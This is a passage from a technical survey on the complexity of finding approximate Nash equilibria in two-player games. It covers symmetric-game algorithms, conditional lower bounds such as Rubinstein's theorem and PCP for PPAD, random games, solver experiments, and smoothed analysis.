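This is smallest at c = 1/√2, where it equals 1 − 1/√2. With these weights, even an unlimited number of repairs would not improve the guarantee. Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina suggest that other weights might improve it, as might using the joint distribution of i and j, since the algorithm currently uses only a. The number of repairs depends on the desired accuracy, not the size of the game, so the running time is polynomial for any fixed δ.

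### How much symmetry helps

The table shows the best guarantee for each kind of game after each change in the record since 2006, leaving out δ. Algorithms for general games also work for symmetric ones.

| Year | General games | Symmetric games |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2007 | 0.3393 | 0.3393 |
| 2011 | 0.3393 | 0.3333 |
| 2022 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 2026 | 0.3092 | 0.2929 |

Symmetry helps these algorithms because they have only one strategy to choose and one regret to reduce. In a general game, a change that lowers one player's regret can raise the other's, so an algorithm has to balance the two.

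The difference between 0.3092 and 0.2929 is only between known algorithms. Nobody has proved that finding a 0.2929-approximate equilibrium is harder in general games than in symmetric ones. Jaillet, Farina and their coauthor compare their result with the 1/3 guarantee for general games, but Li and Li had improved that guarantee two weeks earlier.

Symmetrization does not close the gap, because it can multiply the regret by four. An algorithm for symmetric games would need a guarantee of about 0.077 or lower to match the best known guarantee for general games this way.

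Symmetry seems to help less when there are more players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, reduce finding a very accurate equilibrium of any two-player game to finding a very rough one in a symmetric game with a larger, fixed number of players. The rough equilibrium can have any fixed regret below 1, such as 0.99. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds such rough equilibria in symmetric games with any fixed number of players would therefore also give accurate equilibria of general two-player games.

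Symmetry also improves a conditional guarantee by Amir Ali Ahmadi and Jeffrey Zhang (2021), who used semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation in which the unknowns form a matrix. A rank-1 solution gives an exact equilibrium. A rank-2 solution gives a regret of at most 5/11 in a general game and 1/3 in a symmetric one, but the method does not always find a solution of rank 2 or lower.

### Well-supported equilibria

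The hardness proofs use a stricter notion of approximation, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which every strategy a player uses must earn within ε of the best. A player who chooses a best response 99% of the time and a strategy that earns 1 less the rest of the time has a regret of only 0.01, but meets this condition only for ε = 1.

Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is also an ε-approximate equilibrium. The earlier method of removing bad strategies converts an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one, but getting a well-supported guarantee below 1/2 this way requires starting with regret below 0.01, far smaller than any known polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. The sampling argument avoids this problem because every strategy in the sample is nearly a best response.

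Kontogiannis and Spirakis published the first constant guarantee for well-supported equilibria, 2/3, in 2010. If some cell gives both players at least 1/3, playing it meets this guarantee, because neither player can gain more than 2/3 by deviating. Otherwise, every cell has a payoff below 1/3, so its two payoffs add up to less than 4/3. The algorithm then solves the zero-sum game with payoffs A − B, as Bosse, Byrka and Markakis do.

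Suppose the row player uses row i in the equilibrium of this game, and another row would earn d more in the original game. Switching to that row can't increase the row player's advantage over the column player, so the column player's payoff must also rise by at least d, and the sum of the payoffs by at least 2d. The sum is always at least 0 and below 4/3, so d is below 2/3. The same argument works for the column player. In a win-lose game, either some cell gives both players 1 or the sum never exceeds 1, so the guarantee improves to 1/2.

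Polynomial-time algorithms reached a guarantee of about 1/2 for well-supported equilibria in symmetric games before they did in general games. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2014), in *Approximate well-supported Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games*, gave an algorithm that finds a (1/2 + δ)-well-supported equilibrium of a symmetric game for any positive δ. The best known guarantee for general games was then slightly below 2/3. In 2017 Czumaj and colleagues achieved 1/2 for games in which both payoff matrices equal their own transposes. They also gave an algorithm for general games that returns either a 1/3-approximate equilibrium or a 1/2-well-supported one, but the user can't choose which.

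This advantage lasted nine years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2023), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for 1/2-well-supported Nash equilibria in bimatrix games*, achieved 1/2 for all two-player games, without the extra δ.

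## Lower bounds on approximation that rest on stronger assumptions

The best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee a regret of about 0.31 in general games and 0.29 in symmetric ones. To show that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below some constant, we need a stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P, because the sampling algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time n^O(log n) for any fixed ε. If this task were PPAD-hard, a reduction would turn End of the Line circuits of size n into games with polynomially many strategies. The sampling algorithm would solve those games in time 2^O(log² n), so every problem in PPAD would have an algorithm far faster than exponential, which few complexity theorists expect.

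### ETH for PPAD and Rubinstein's theorem

ETH for PPAD is the assumption that End of the Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the size of the circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor polynomial in log n. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) proposed it by analogy with the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) for 3-SAT. The main evidence for it is that an algorithm that can run the circuits but not inspect them provably needs exponential time.

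Rubinstein proved in 2016 that if ETH for PPAD is true, there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n×n game takes time

n^(log^(1−o(1)) n),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Apart from this term, the bound matches the sampling algorithm. It rules out running times such as n^(1/ε), which Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem had left open.

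The bound also applies to symmetric games, with a smaller ε. If we rescale a game's payoffs to lie between 1/2 and 1 before symmetrizing it, neither role is worth more than twice as much as the other. A small regret then grows by at most a constant factor when we translate an approximate equilibrium back to the original game.

Rubinstein's proof gives no explicit value for ε, which is extremely small. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a regret of 0.01 would not contradict the theorem, so nothing shows that 0.29 or 0.31 is close to the lowest regret such an algorithm can guarantee.

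A reduction that proves a bound of this kind has to produce a huge game. The sampling algorithm solves a game with N strategies in about N^(log N) = 2^((log N)²) steps, ignoring constants. Under ETH for PPAD, this number of steps must be at least about 2ⁿ, so log N has to be about √n or more. For n = 10,000, the game has about 2¹⁰⁰ strategies per player. An algorithm that took N³ steps on such games would solve End of the Line in about 2³⁰⁰ steps instead of 2^10,000.

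### Birthday repetition

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein build a game of this size from one with 2n small players, n on each side. Each small player has two actions and plays separate two-player games with three small players on the other side. In the earlier reductions, the two large players each choose one small player and an action for it. If they choose at random, the two small players they choose interact with probability 3/n, so these interactions barely affect the average payoff. The large players could ignore them and still be in an approximate equilibrium with constant regret.

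In birthday repetition, each large player instead chooses a block of about √n small players and an action for each of them. Two such blocks form about n pairs of small players, and on average about three of these pairs interact, however large n is. The name refers to the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday even though a year has 365 days. The drawback is the number of strategies, because a block of √n small players has 2^√n combinations of actions.

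Babichenko and colleagues divide each side into blocks in advance, so that no two blocks share more than 18 interactions. They must also make the large players choose all their blocks about equally often. Chen and Deng used a large version of Matching Pennies for a similar purpose, but its stakes were exponentially large. Here the stakes must stay constant, so Babichenko and colleagues use a hide-and-seek game that Ingo Althöfer devised. The hider picks one location, the seeker picks half of the locations, and the seeker wins if the hider's location is among them.

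Letting the seeker check many locations makes the game sensitive to small biases in the hider's choice. Suppose there are 100 locations and the hider uses only 50 of them. A seeker who checks one location can then win with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, while a seeker who checks 50 can always win instead of winning half the time. The hider must therefore choose almost uniformly in an approximate equilibrium. Each large player plays this game twice, hiding among their own blocks and seeking among the other player's. With about √n blocks, there are at most about 2^√n ways to choose half of them, so the game does not become much larger.

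### When most players must be satisfied

A large player's regret is an average over many small players, so it hardly changes if a small fraction of them choose badly. Birthday repetition therefore has to start from a problem that remains hard even when a small fraction of the small players may have arbitrarily large regret.

Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that there are constants ε and δ for which it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates in a circuit with loops, each to within ε. They show that the conjecture has an equivalent form for the game of small players, where at most a fraction δ of the players may have a regret above ε. Rubinstein had already proved that the circuit problem is PPAD-hard for some constant ε if every gate must be satisfied to within ε.

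The conjecture became known as PCP for PPAD, after the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. Under that theorem, every true statement of an NP problem has a proof that a verifier can check, with high confidence, by reading a few randomly chosen bits. If the conjecture is true, PPAD has a complete problem with a similar property, since checking a few random gates would detect values that violate many of them.

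The original conjecture also requires a quasilinear reduction, which turns circuits of size n into a problem of size n times a power of log n. Suppose the problem with m small players takes time 2^(m^α). Birthday repetition turns it into a game with about N = 2^√m strategies, which then takes time

N^((log N)^(2α−1)).

Under ETH for PPAD, a quasilinear reduction from End of the Line would give α = 1, up to logarithmic factors, and therefore a lower bound of about N^(log N). With α = 3/4, the bound would be N^√(log N), which is still more than polynomial. A reduction that squared the size would give α = 1/2 and a bound of only N.

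### A proof without the conjecture

Rubinstein's 2016 proof avoids the conjecture by returning to fixed points. The two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a mixed strategy that represents a point in a high-dimensional cube. Alice wants her point x to be close to Bob's, and Bob wants his to be close to f(x), where the function f encodes an End of the Line graph. Both can be satisfied only near a fixed point of f.

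A constant regret guarantees only that the points are close in most coordinates. In older constructions, consecutive vertices of a path were neighbours in a grid and differed in very few coordinates, so most coordinates could be nearly fixed anywhere along the path. Rubinstein instead represents the vertices by an error-correcting code, in which any two codewords differ in a constant fraction of their digits. The function must then move many coordinates at once, except near the ends of paths. Points far from every codeword move in one default direction, so they can't be fixed points either.

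The code creates another difficulty because an average digit of a codeword depends on a constant fraction of the original bits, while Bob's payoff depends on one pure strategy of Alice's at a time, which can describe only about √n coordinates. Rubinstein therefore rewrites End of the Line so that each step along a path changes only a few bits, and a counter indicates which ones. Bob can then calculate how the codeword changes without decoding all of it. Each vertex also comes with a proof that it is valid, which the players can check and update by reading about √n coordinates. Since the strategies already describe that many coordinates, Rubinstein's proof does not need birthday repetition. It also shows that End of the Line remains PPAD-complete when the circuits have constant depth.

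### PCP for PPAD becomes a theorem

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, including the quasilinear reduction. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" and attributes its manuscripts to an unreleased internal model.

Some hardness results that depended on the conjecture now need no assumption. It is PPAD-hard to find strategies that nearly satisfy most players of a large game, even if each player has only two actions and interacts with only three others. For two-player games, it is PPAD-hard to find an approximate equilibrium whose error is a small constant fraction of the players' payoffs. This is consistent with the sampling algorithm, whose error is small only relative to the full range of payoffs. For example, a guarantee that a player's regret is at most 0.01 is useless if the player's best response earns 0.001.

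The theorem also has consequences for markets. In *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) studied a market for assigning goods such as dormitory rooms, in which people use artificial money to buy probabilities of receiving each good. They proved that if PCP for PPAD is true, finding prices and an allocation with a small constant error is PPAD-hard, even when every good is worth 0, 1/2 or 1 to each person. Without the conjecture, they could prove this only for errors that shrink in proportion to the number of buyers. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) showed that such a hardness result is equivalent to the conjecture for another kind of market, in which each buyer receives a nearly optimal bundle.

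Unless PPAD = P, the problem cannot be PPAD-hard when the allowed fraction δ of violated gates is large. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every δ above 1/5. For Pure-Circuit, the simplified circuit problem, they reached every δ above 1/8 when each value is the input of exactly one gate. Their algorithm ignores some gates so that the remaining loops break into groups of constant size, then solves each group by exhaustive search. It needs to ignore little more than a quarter of the gates with two inputs, and at most half the gates in these Pure-Circuit problems have two inputs, which gives the 1/8. They also showed that satisfying every gate to within ε is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and can be done in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

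Together with birthday repetition, OpenAI's theorem gives a second proof of Rubinstein's lower bound of about n^(log n) for two-player games. Like Rubinstein's proof, it assumes ETH for PPAD, because the theorem does not establish how long End of the Line takes to solve. The new exponent is slightly better, since it falls short of log n only by a power of log log n.

### How the running time depends on the accuracy

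The exponent of the sampling algorithm is proportional to log N/ε², where N is the number of strategies, so halving the allowed regret makes it four times as large. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved that this is essentially unavoidable. If ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD are both true, and ε slowly approaches zero as N grows, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time

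N^((log N/ε²)^(1−o(1))).

Golowich generated the results with GPT-5.6 and published them in September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI released its proof. The bound now depends only on ETH for PPAD and holds for ε down to about 1/√N. For smaller ε, the sampling algorithm would draw more samples than there are strategies, and searching over supports would be faster.

Ordinary birthday repetition gives a lower bound whose exponent grows only as 1/ε. With m small players on each side and blocks of size k, two blocks share about k²/m interactions. If k is much smaller than √m, most pairs of blocks share none, so the average payoffs are multiplied by about k²/m. The allowed regret must shrink in the same proportion, so ε is about k²/m. Since log N is about k, m is about (log N)²/ε, and a lower bound of 2^m becomes N^(log N/ε).

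Golowich gives the two large players blocks of different sizes. Each of the right player's blocks contains t small players and each of the left player's contains about m/t, so any two blocks still share a constant number of interactions on average. The left player would then need 2^(m/t) combinations of actions for each block, which is far too many, so Golowich allows only about 2^t. These are chosen so that their mixtures can still represent every set of values for the block, but on a scale reduced by a factor of about t/√m. Additional payoffs stop the left player from using mixtures that don't represent valid values.

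The allowed regret ε is now about t/√m, and log N is about t, so m is about (log N)²/ε² and 2^m becomes N^(log N/ε²). For m = 1,000,000 and t = 100, ordinary birthday repetition with blocks of 100 and Golowich's construction both give roughly 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, ignoring smaller factors. Birthday repetition scales the payoffs down to about 0.01, while Golowich's construction keeps them at about 0.1.

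### The refutation of the ordinary hypothesis

OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, which disproved ETH with a running time of about 2^O(n log log n/√log n), also applies to End of the Line. We can write a formula with about one variable per gate that is true exactly when a string is a solution, and then use the algorithm to find a solution.

This does not contradict ETH for PPAD. As Deng and colleagues point out, the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a power of log n, and the original statement of ETH for PPAD already allows for such factors. Even for n = 2¹⁰⁰, √log n is 10 and log log n is about 6.6, so the exponent falls by a factor of only about 1.5, ignoring constants. However, a 3-SAT algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute ETH for PPAD. The refutation of ETH is a reason to trust the PPAD version a little less, because the evidence for ETH was of much the same kind.

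The refutation matters more directly for approximate equilibria with a high total payoff. Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction shows that requiring a high total payoff makes finding an exact equilibrium NP-hard. In the approximate version, the goal is to find an ε-approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Sampling does this in time N^O(log N), because the sampled strategies also approximately preserve the players' payoffs. The approximate version is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard.

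Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved in 2015 that, if ETH is true, solving this problem takes about as long as the sampling algorithm does for some constant ε. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani later proved a similar bound for explicit values of ε approaching 1/8. ETH is now known to be false, so these theorems no longer give a lower bound as stated. But Computational Complexity notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, and here a weaker hypothesis is enough.

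The 2015 reduction turns a formula of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n strategies, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for high-payoff approximate equilibria would therefore solve SAT in time 2^Õ(√n), so no such algorithm exists if SAT cannot be solved that fast. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict this assumption because it is much slower. For n = 10,000, the term n log log n/√log n in its exponent is about 10,000, while √n is 100. The stronger assumption that SAT takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), which is also compatible with the new algorithm, recovers a lower bound of N^(log^(1−o(1)) N).

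Another theorem in Golowich's paper assumes ETH and concerns free games, in which a verifier sends independent random questions to two cooperating players. The task is to estimate how often the players can give acceptable answers. The proof uses ETH only to rule out algorithms that take time 2^(m^(1−η)), for some positive η, on a constraint problem with m variables. The new algorithm is slower than that, so this theorem, too, still holds under a weaker assumption.

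### Rough approximations with many players

We can't yet show that a regret of 0.2 is hard to achieve with two players. But under ETH for PPAD, any fixed regret below 1 is hard to achieve with enough players, because Deng and colleagues' reduction to symmetric games with more players extends Rubinstein's bound to those games. The bound has nearly the same form, with the size of the payoff table replacing the number of strategies, and it holds even if every payoff is 0 or 1.

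Their proof, which they found with the help of AI tools, starts from a two-player game that is hard to solve to within some small δ. In the new game, each of C players chooses a sequence of t pairs, where each pair consists of a row and a column of the original game. The payoffs are determined in t rounds:

1. Collect the pairs that the players chose for this round. Their rows form a mixed strategy for the row player, and their columns form one for the column player.
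2. Give each pair a score, which is the average of its row's payoff against the mixed columns and its column's payoff against the mixed rows.
3. Reduce the weights of the sequences with the lowest scores until the total weight has fallen by a fixed factor q. These weights also determine how much each sequence counts in the next round.

A player earns 1 if their sequence keeps its full weight in all t rounds, and 0 otherwise. The total weight at the end is qᵗ times the original, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ, whatever the players do.

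To recover an equilibrium of the original game, an algorithm runs the same rounds on the players' mixed strategies. If nearly all the weight in some round is on pairs with almost the highest score, the mixed rows and columns of that round are a δ-approximate equilibrium. Suppose this never happens. Then every round has enough low-scoring pairs for the whole reduction in weight to fall on them, and a sequence with the best pair for each round never loses weight. When C is large, the pairs that the players draw are close to what would be expected from their mixed strategies, so any player could earn nearly 1 by switching to this sequence. The players' average regret would then be close to 1, which is impossible in an ε-approximate equilibrium.

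For δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.99, we can take q = 0.95, and the average payoff falls below 0.005 after 104 rounds. The number of players is very large but does not depend on the number of rows and columns. The same proof works if a fixed fraction of the players, such as 90%, may have any regret.

The number of players needed for hardness must grow as ε approaches 1, because a known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a regret of 1 − 1/p for p players. For example, it achieves 0.99 for up to 100 players. In their current analysis, Deng and colleagues need a number of players that grows faster than any power of 1/(1 − ε). They left open whether a number proportional to 1/(1 − ε) would be enough.

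### Bounds that need no assumption

We can prove lower bounds without any complexity assumption if we limit how an algorithm gets information about the game. Rubinstein showed that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n-player game takes 2^Ω(n) queries if the algorithm can only ask for the payoffs of combinations of actions. This approach does not help with two players, because an algorithm can read the whole payoff table in m² queries when each player has m actions.

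For two players, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou studied algorithms that fix a list of candidate strategies without using the game's payoffs, as the sampling algorithm does. They showed that the list must have n^Ω(log n) entries. Their proof also uses Althöfer's game of hide-and-seek. In a game with 1,024 rows, only 10 of them useful hiding places, the seeker has a column for each of the 252 ways to choose five of those 10. In an approximate equilibrium, the hider must play almost uniformly on the 10 useful rows. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 rows, and each candidate works only for sets that overlap heavily with one another, so the list must be long. But hide-and-seek is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so an algorithm that uses the payoffs can solve it by linear programming.

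Pravesh Kothari and Ruta Mehta proved a stronger bound in 2018 for algorithms based on sums of squares, a family of increasingly accurate convex relaxations. These algorithms look for a table of numbers that could be the averages of all products of up to d of the unknown probabilities x_i and y_j, rather than for the probabilities themselves. Semidefinite programming finds a table that satisfies many of the conditions that true averages must satisfy. Larger values of d give more accurate tables, but a table has about nᵈ entries.

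In Kothari and Mehta's model, the algorithm has access only to this table, not the payoffs. It uses the table to list candidate strategies, which a separate procedure checks against the real game. They proved that, for some constant ε, either the table or the list must have size n^Ω(log n). For exact equilibria, the bound is 2^Ω(n). To prove this, they construct a large family of games that all have the same table as a valid solution, but no two of the games have approximate equilibria that are close together. Each candidate therefore works for at most one game in the family, and the algorithm cannot use the table to determine which game it has to solve. The bound does not cover algorithms that use the payoffs directly, such as Lemke–Howson.

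## Random games, perturbed games and computational experiments

The hardness results so far concern the worst case and leave open whether typical games are hard to solve. Researchers have studied this question by drawing payoffs at random, running solvers on test games, and adding random noise to hard games.

### Random games usually have small equilibria

Suppose we draw every payoff of an n×n game independently from the same continuous distribution. A given row is the best reply to a given column with probability 1/n, and vice versa. Each of the n² cells is therefore a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1. As n grows, the probability that there are none approaches 1/e, or about 0.37.

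In *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) showed that a large random game almost always has an equilibrium in which each player uses two strategies. Given two rows, we can plot each column as a point whose coordinates are the column player's payoffs against those rows. The best responses to mixtures of the two rows are the corners on the upper right boundary of the points' convex hull. If this boundary has N edges on average, a given pair of columns forms an edge with probability N divided by the number of pairs of columns. The same is true of rows when we exchange the players. An equilibrium needs both pairs to form edges, so the expected number of these equilibria is N².

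N grows in proportion to log n for uniformly distributed payoffs and √(log n) for normally distributed ones. Bárány and colleagues also bounded the variance of N, which let them prove that the probability of having no such equilibrium is, up to a constant factor, at most 1/log² n for uniform payoffs and 1/log n for normal ones. An algorithm that tries supports of size 1, then size 2, and so on therefore takes time of order n³ log log n with high probability.

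The algorithm's average running time could still be exponential. When it finds no equilibrium with small supports, it needs a fallback such as Lemke–Howson, whose number of steps has an upper bound of about 2.598ⁿ. For n = 100 this is about 10⁴¹, and multiplying it by a failure probability of 1/log n makes little difference. For this bound to give a polynomial average, failures would have to be exponentially rare.

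*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes polynomial time on average for most random win-lose games. It was still an open question in October 2025 whether any algorithm could do this for random games. Each payoff in the paper's model is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A cell that gives both players 1 is an equilibrium, and if p is at least 0.977/√n, the probability that no such cell exists is at most 2.598⁻ⁿ. The algorithm then needs its slower fallback so rarely that the average running time stays polynomial. For smaller p, it usually looks for a cycle of winning replies such that no strategy outside the cycle wins against more than one strategy on it. An equilibrium of the game restricted to such a cycle is also an equilibrium of the whole game. The result covers every p of the form c/nᵃ except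 for some ranges near 1/n and 1/√n.

### Why symmetric games have more pure equilibria

In a random symmetric game, we draw only the matrix A and set B = Aᵀ. Each strategy i then has one best reply f(i), which is the same for both players and equally likely to be any of the n strategies. A symmetric pure equilibrium is a strategy i with f(i) = i. An asymmetric one is a pair of different strategies i and j with f(i) = j and f(j) = i, and swapping the players' strategies gives another equilibrium.

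In a random symmetric game with n strategies, each strategy is its own best reply with probability 1/n, so the expected number of symmetric pure equilibria is 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different strategies, and the two strategies in a pair are best replies to each other with probability 1/n², so the expected number of mirrored pairs of asymmetric equilibria approaches 1/2 as n grows. Stanford (1996), in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, proved that the distributions of both numbers approach Poisson distributions with these means. The probability of at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.777, compared with 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632 for general random games.

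The extra 0.5 in the exponent is the net effect of two changes. In a general game, the n diagonal cells contribute 1/n to the expected number of equilibria, because each must satisfy two independent conditions. In a symmetric game the two conditions are the same, so the diagonal contributes 1. The cells off the diagonal contribute about 1 in a general game, but in a symmetric game they come in mirrored pairs, so there are half as many independent chances of an equilibrium.

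Symmetry makes a random game more likely to have a pure equilibrium, which a simple search of the payoff table can find. This advantage disappears if the players must use the same strategy, because the probability that a symmetric pure equilibrium exists approaches 0.632, the same limit as for any pure equilibrium in a random game without symmetry.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) extends this kind of counting to longer cycles of best replies. A given cycle through ℓ rows and ℓ columns (a pure equilibrium when ℓ = 1) normally has probability n^(−2ℓ). But in a symmetric game, a cycle that is its own mirror image has probability n^(−ℓ), because half the conditions repeat the other half.

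### Small supports in random symmetric games

Bárány and colleagues' theorem does not cover symmetric games, because A and B are no longer independent. In *On symmetric bimatrix games*, Ferenc Forgó generated 500 symmetric games with 12 strategies and 500 with 15, drawing the payoffs uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 100, and found all their extreme equilibria with a solver. The table shows how many strategies each player uses in the equilibrium with the smallest support.

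| Smallest support | Symmetric equilibrium, n = 12 | Symmetric equilibrium, n = 15 | Any equilibrium, n = 12 | Any equilibrium, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 66.8% | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 22.6% | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| 3 or more | 12.8% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

About 99% of the games had a symmetric equilibrium with at most four strategies. Forgó conjectured that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, supports of size up to four are enough to find a symmetric equilibrium, up to three for an asymmetric one and up to two for any equilibrium. He proved the claim about symmetric equilibria for games made by symmetrizing a random general game. The general game usually has an equilibrium with two rows and two columns, which become four strategies in the symmetric game.

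Forgó doubted that two strategies would be enough for a symmetric equilibrium, because the results for 12 and 15 strategies were similar. But these sizes are too close to settle the question. If the proportion of failures shrank like 1/log n, it would fall from 12.8% at n = 12 to only 11.7% at n = 15, a change too small to detect with 500 games of each size. It would still be above 2% at n = 1,000,000.

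The geometric argument for general games suggests that two strategies may be enough to support a symmetric equilibrium when n is large. In a symmetric game, a pair of strategies supports a symmetric equilibrium if it forms one edge of the boundary, so the expected number of these equilibria is N, which grows with n. In Forgó's data, the average number rose from about 1.5 per game at n = 12 to 1.7 at n = 15. The average could grow even if many games had no such equilibrium, so this isn't a proof.

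Most equilibria in these games have larger supports. Forgó found 17,644 equilibria in the games with 12 strategies and 37,904 in those with 15, and the most common support sizes were around 4 and 5. A search that starts with small supports succeeds because it needs to find only one equilibrium.

Approximate equilibria of large random games are even easier to find. Both players can mix evenly over all n strategies without looking at the payoffs, and a theorem by Panagiota Panagopoulou and Paul Spirakis, cited by Forgó, implies that their regret is then at most √(ln n/n) with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For n = 10,000 this bound is about 0.03, far below the 0.29 that the best polynomial-time algorithm guarantees for every symmetric game.

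### Testing solvers

Games with random payoffs may be unlike the games that economists study. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) therefore used GAMUT, a program that generates many types of games from the research literature. The paper compared Lemke–Howson with a search that tries small supports of equal size first and skips strategies that are clearly worse than others against the opponent's remaining options. Each algorithm was tested on 100 games of each of 24 types, with 300 actions per player and a limit of 30 minutes per game.

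The support search had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson for every type of game and solved fewer games for only one type. It also solved all the uniformly random games tested, which had up to 1,000 actions, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

Many of the GAMUT games have pure equilibria, which the support search checks first. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the search's success reflects both the algorithm and the games that researchers choose to study. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) similarly reports that, in five types of GAMUT game, a simple search always found the pure strategies with the lowest regret within two seconds.

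The hardest games in Porter and colleagues' tests had negatively correlated payoffs, so that what was good for one player tended to be bad for the other. At a correlation of −0.9, neither algorithm solved any of the games. Small equilibria are rare in such games. At a correlation of −1, however, the games are zero-sum and linear programming solves them, so the failure of these two algorithms does not show that every method would fail.

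Lemke–Howson does much better if it can abandon a long path and try another starting label. Gatti, Patrini and colleagues, in *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games*, tested this on 12 types of GAMUT game with 150 actions per player and a 10-minute limit. In 11 of them, the version with restarts solved every game, in less than 0.3 seconds on average, while Porter and colleagues' support search solved between 60% and 100%. In the other type, where the correlation between the players' payoffs varies at random, the version with restarts solved 80% of the games and the support search solved 20%.

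Experimental studies have reached different conclusions about how ordinary Lemke–Howson scales on random games. Codenotti and colleagues fitted its running time with a polynomial of degree seven, while Gatti and colleagues described the growth in its average number of steps as exponential. Polynomial and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a limited range. For example, n⁷ and 1.08ⁿ both grow by a factor of about 2,200 between n = 50 and n = 150, but by n = 1,000 the exponential is far larger.

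Recent experiments also show that results depend heavily on the type of game. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) describes a method that took about 10 seconds per game on ten random 500×500 games, but both payoff matrices in each game had rank 2, which by itself makes finding an equilibrium easy. *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (2025) compares algorithms on 100 games of each GAMUT type and notes that no algorithm is best on all of them.

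A sample can also miss rare hard games. If an algorithm quickly solves 500 games drawn at random, it could still be slow on as many as 0.6% of the games in the distribution, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it takes exponential time on those games, they determine its average running time.

### Adding noise to a hard game

Smoothed analysis combines worst-case and random games. An adversary chooses any game, and random noise then changes every payoff slightly. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if its average running time is polynomial in n and 1/σ for every original game, where σ is the size of the noise. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that a version of the simplex method runs in smoothed polynomial time, which helps explain why the method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst cases. Inspired by the theorem on random games, they conjectured that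 two-player equilibria could also be found in smoothed polynomial time.

Some hard games become easy with a little noise in the payoffs. Gatti and colleagues took one of Savani and von Stengel's hard games, with 16 strategies per player, and changed its payoffs by up to 10⁻¹⁰. Lemke–Howson then needed fewer than 10 steps.

But Chen and colleagues showed that the conjecture is false unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, it changes each strategy's expected payoff by at most σ. A player with no regret in the noisy game therefore has a regret of at most 2σ in the original game. With σ = 1/nᶜ, a fast algorithm for noisy games would find approximate equilibria that are PPAD-hard to find. *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006) states the result for uniform and normally distributed noise, and it applies to every algorithm,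 including Lemke–Howson.

This argument is not enough when the noise stays the same size as n grows. An equilibrium of the noisy game then guarantees only constant regret in the original game, and the sampling algorithm can already achieve that in time n^O(log n). Chen and colleagues conjectured that noise of constant size would make the problem easy.

Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) also disproved this, under the same assumption about PPAD, in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*. They start with a small hard game and replace each strategy with many copies, so each payoff becomes a large block of equal numbers. Suppose the noise is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and the column player mixes evenly over 10,000 copies of a column. The noise in a row's expected payoff is then typically about 0.001, while the original payoff is unchanged.

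This works only if the players spread their probability over many copies. Within a block, the copies differ only by noise, as in a random game, so the game could have an equilibrium on a few cells where the noise favours both players. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a large random zero-sum game before the noise. A cell that is very good for one player is then usually bad for the other. For example, a random 10×10 zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium with probability about 1 in 9,200.

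Boodaghians and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the combined game is spread over many strategies, even after the noise is added. The zero-sum game and the noise then both average out, and adding up the probabilities of the copies gives an approximate equilibrium of the small hard game.

This is consistent with the theorem on random games, which applies only when every payoff has the same average and the two players' payoffs are independent. Here the averages differ between blocks, and the zero-sum game links the players' payoffs. Adding random noise does not remove the structure that makes the underlying game hard.

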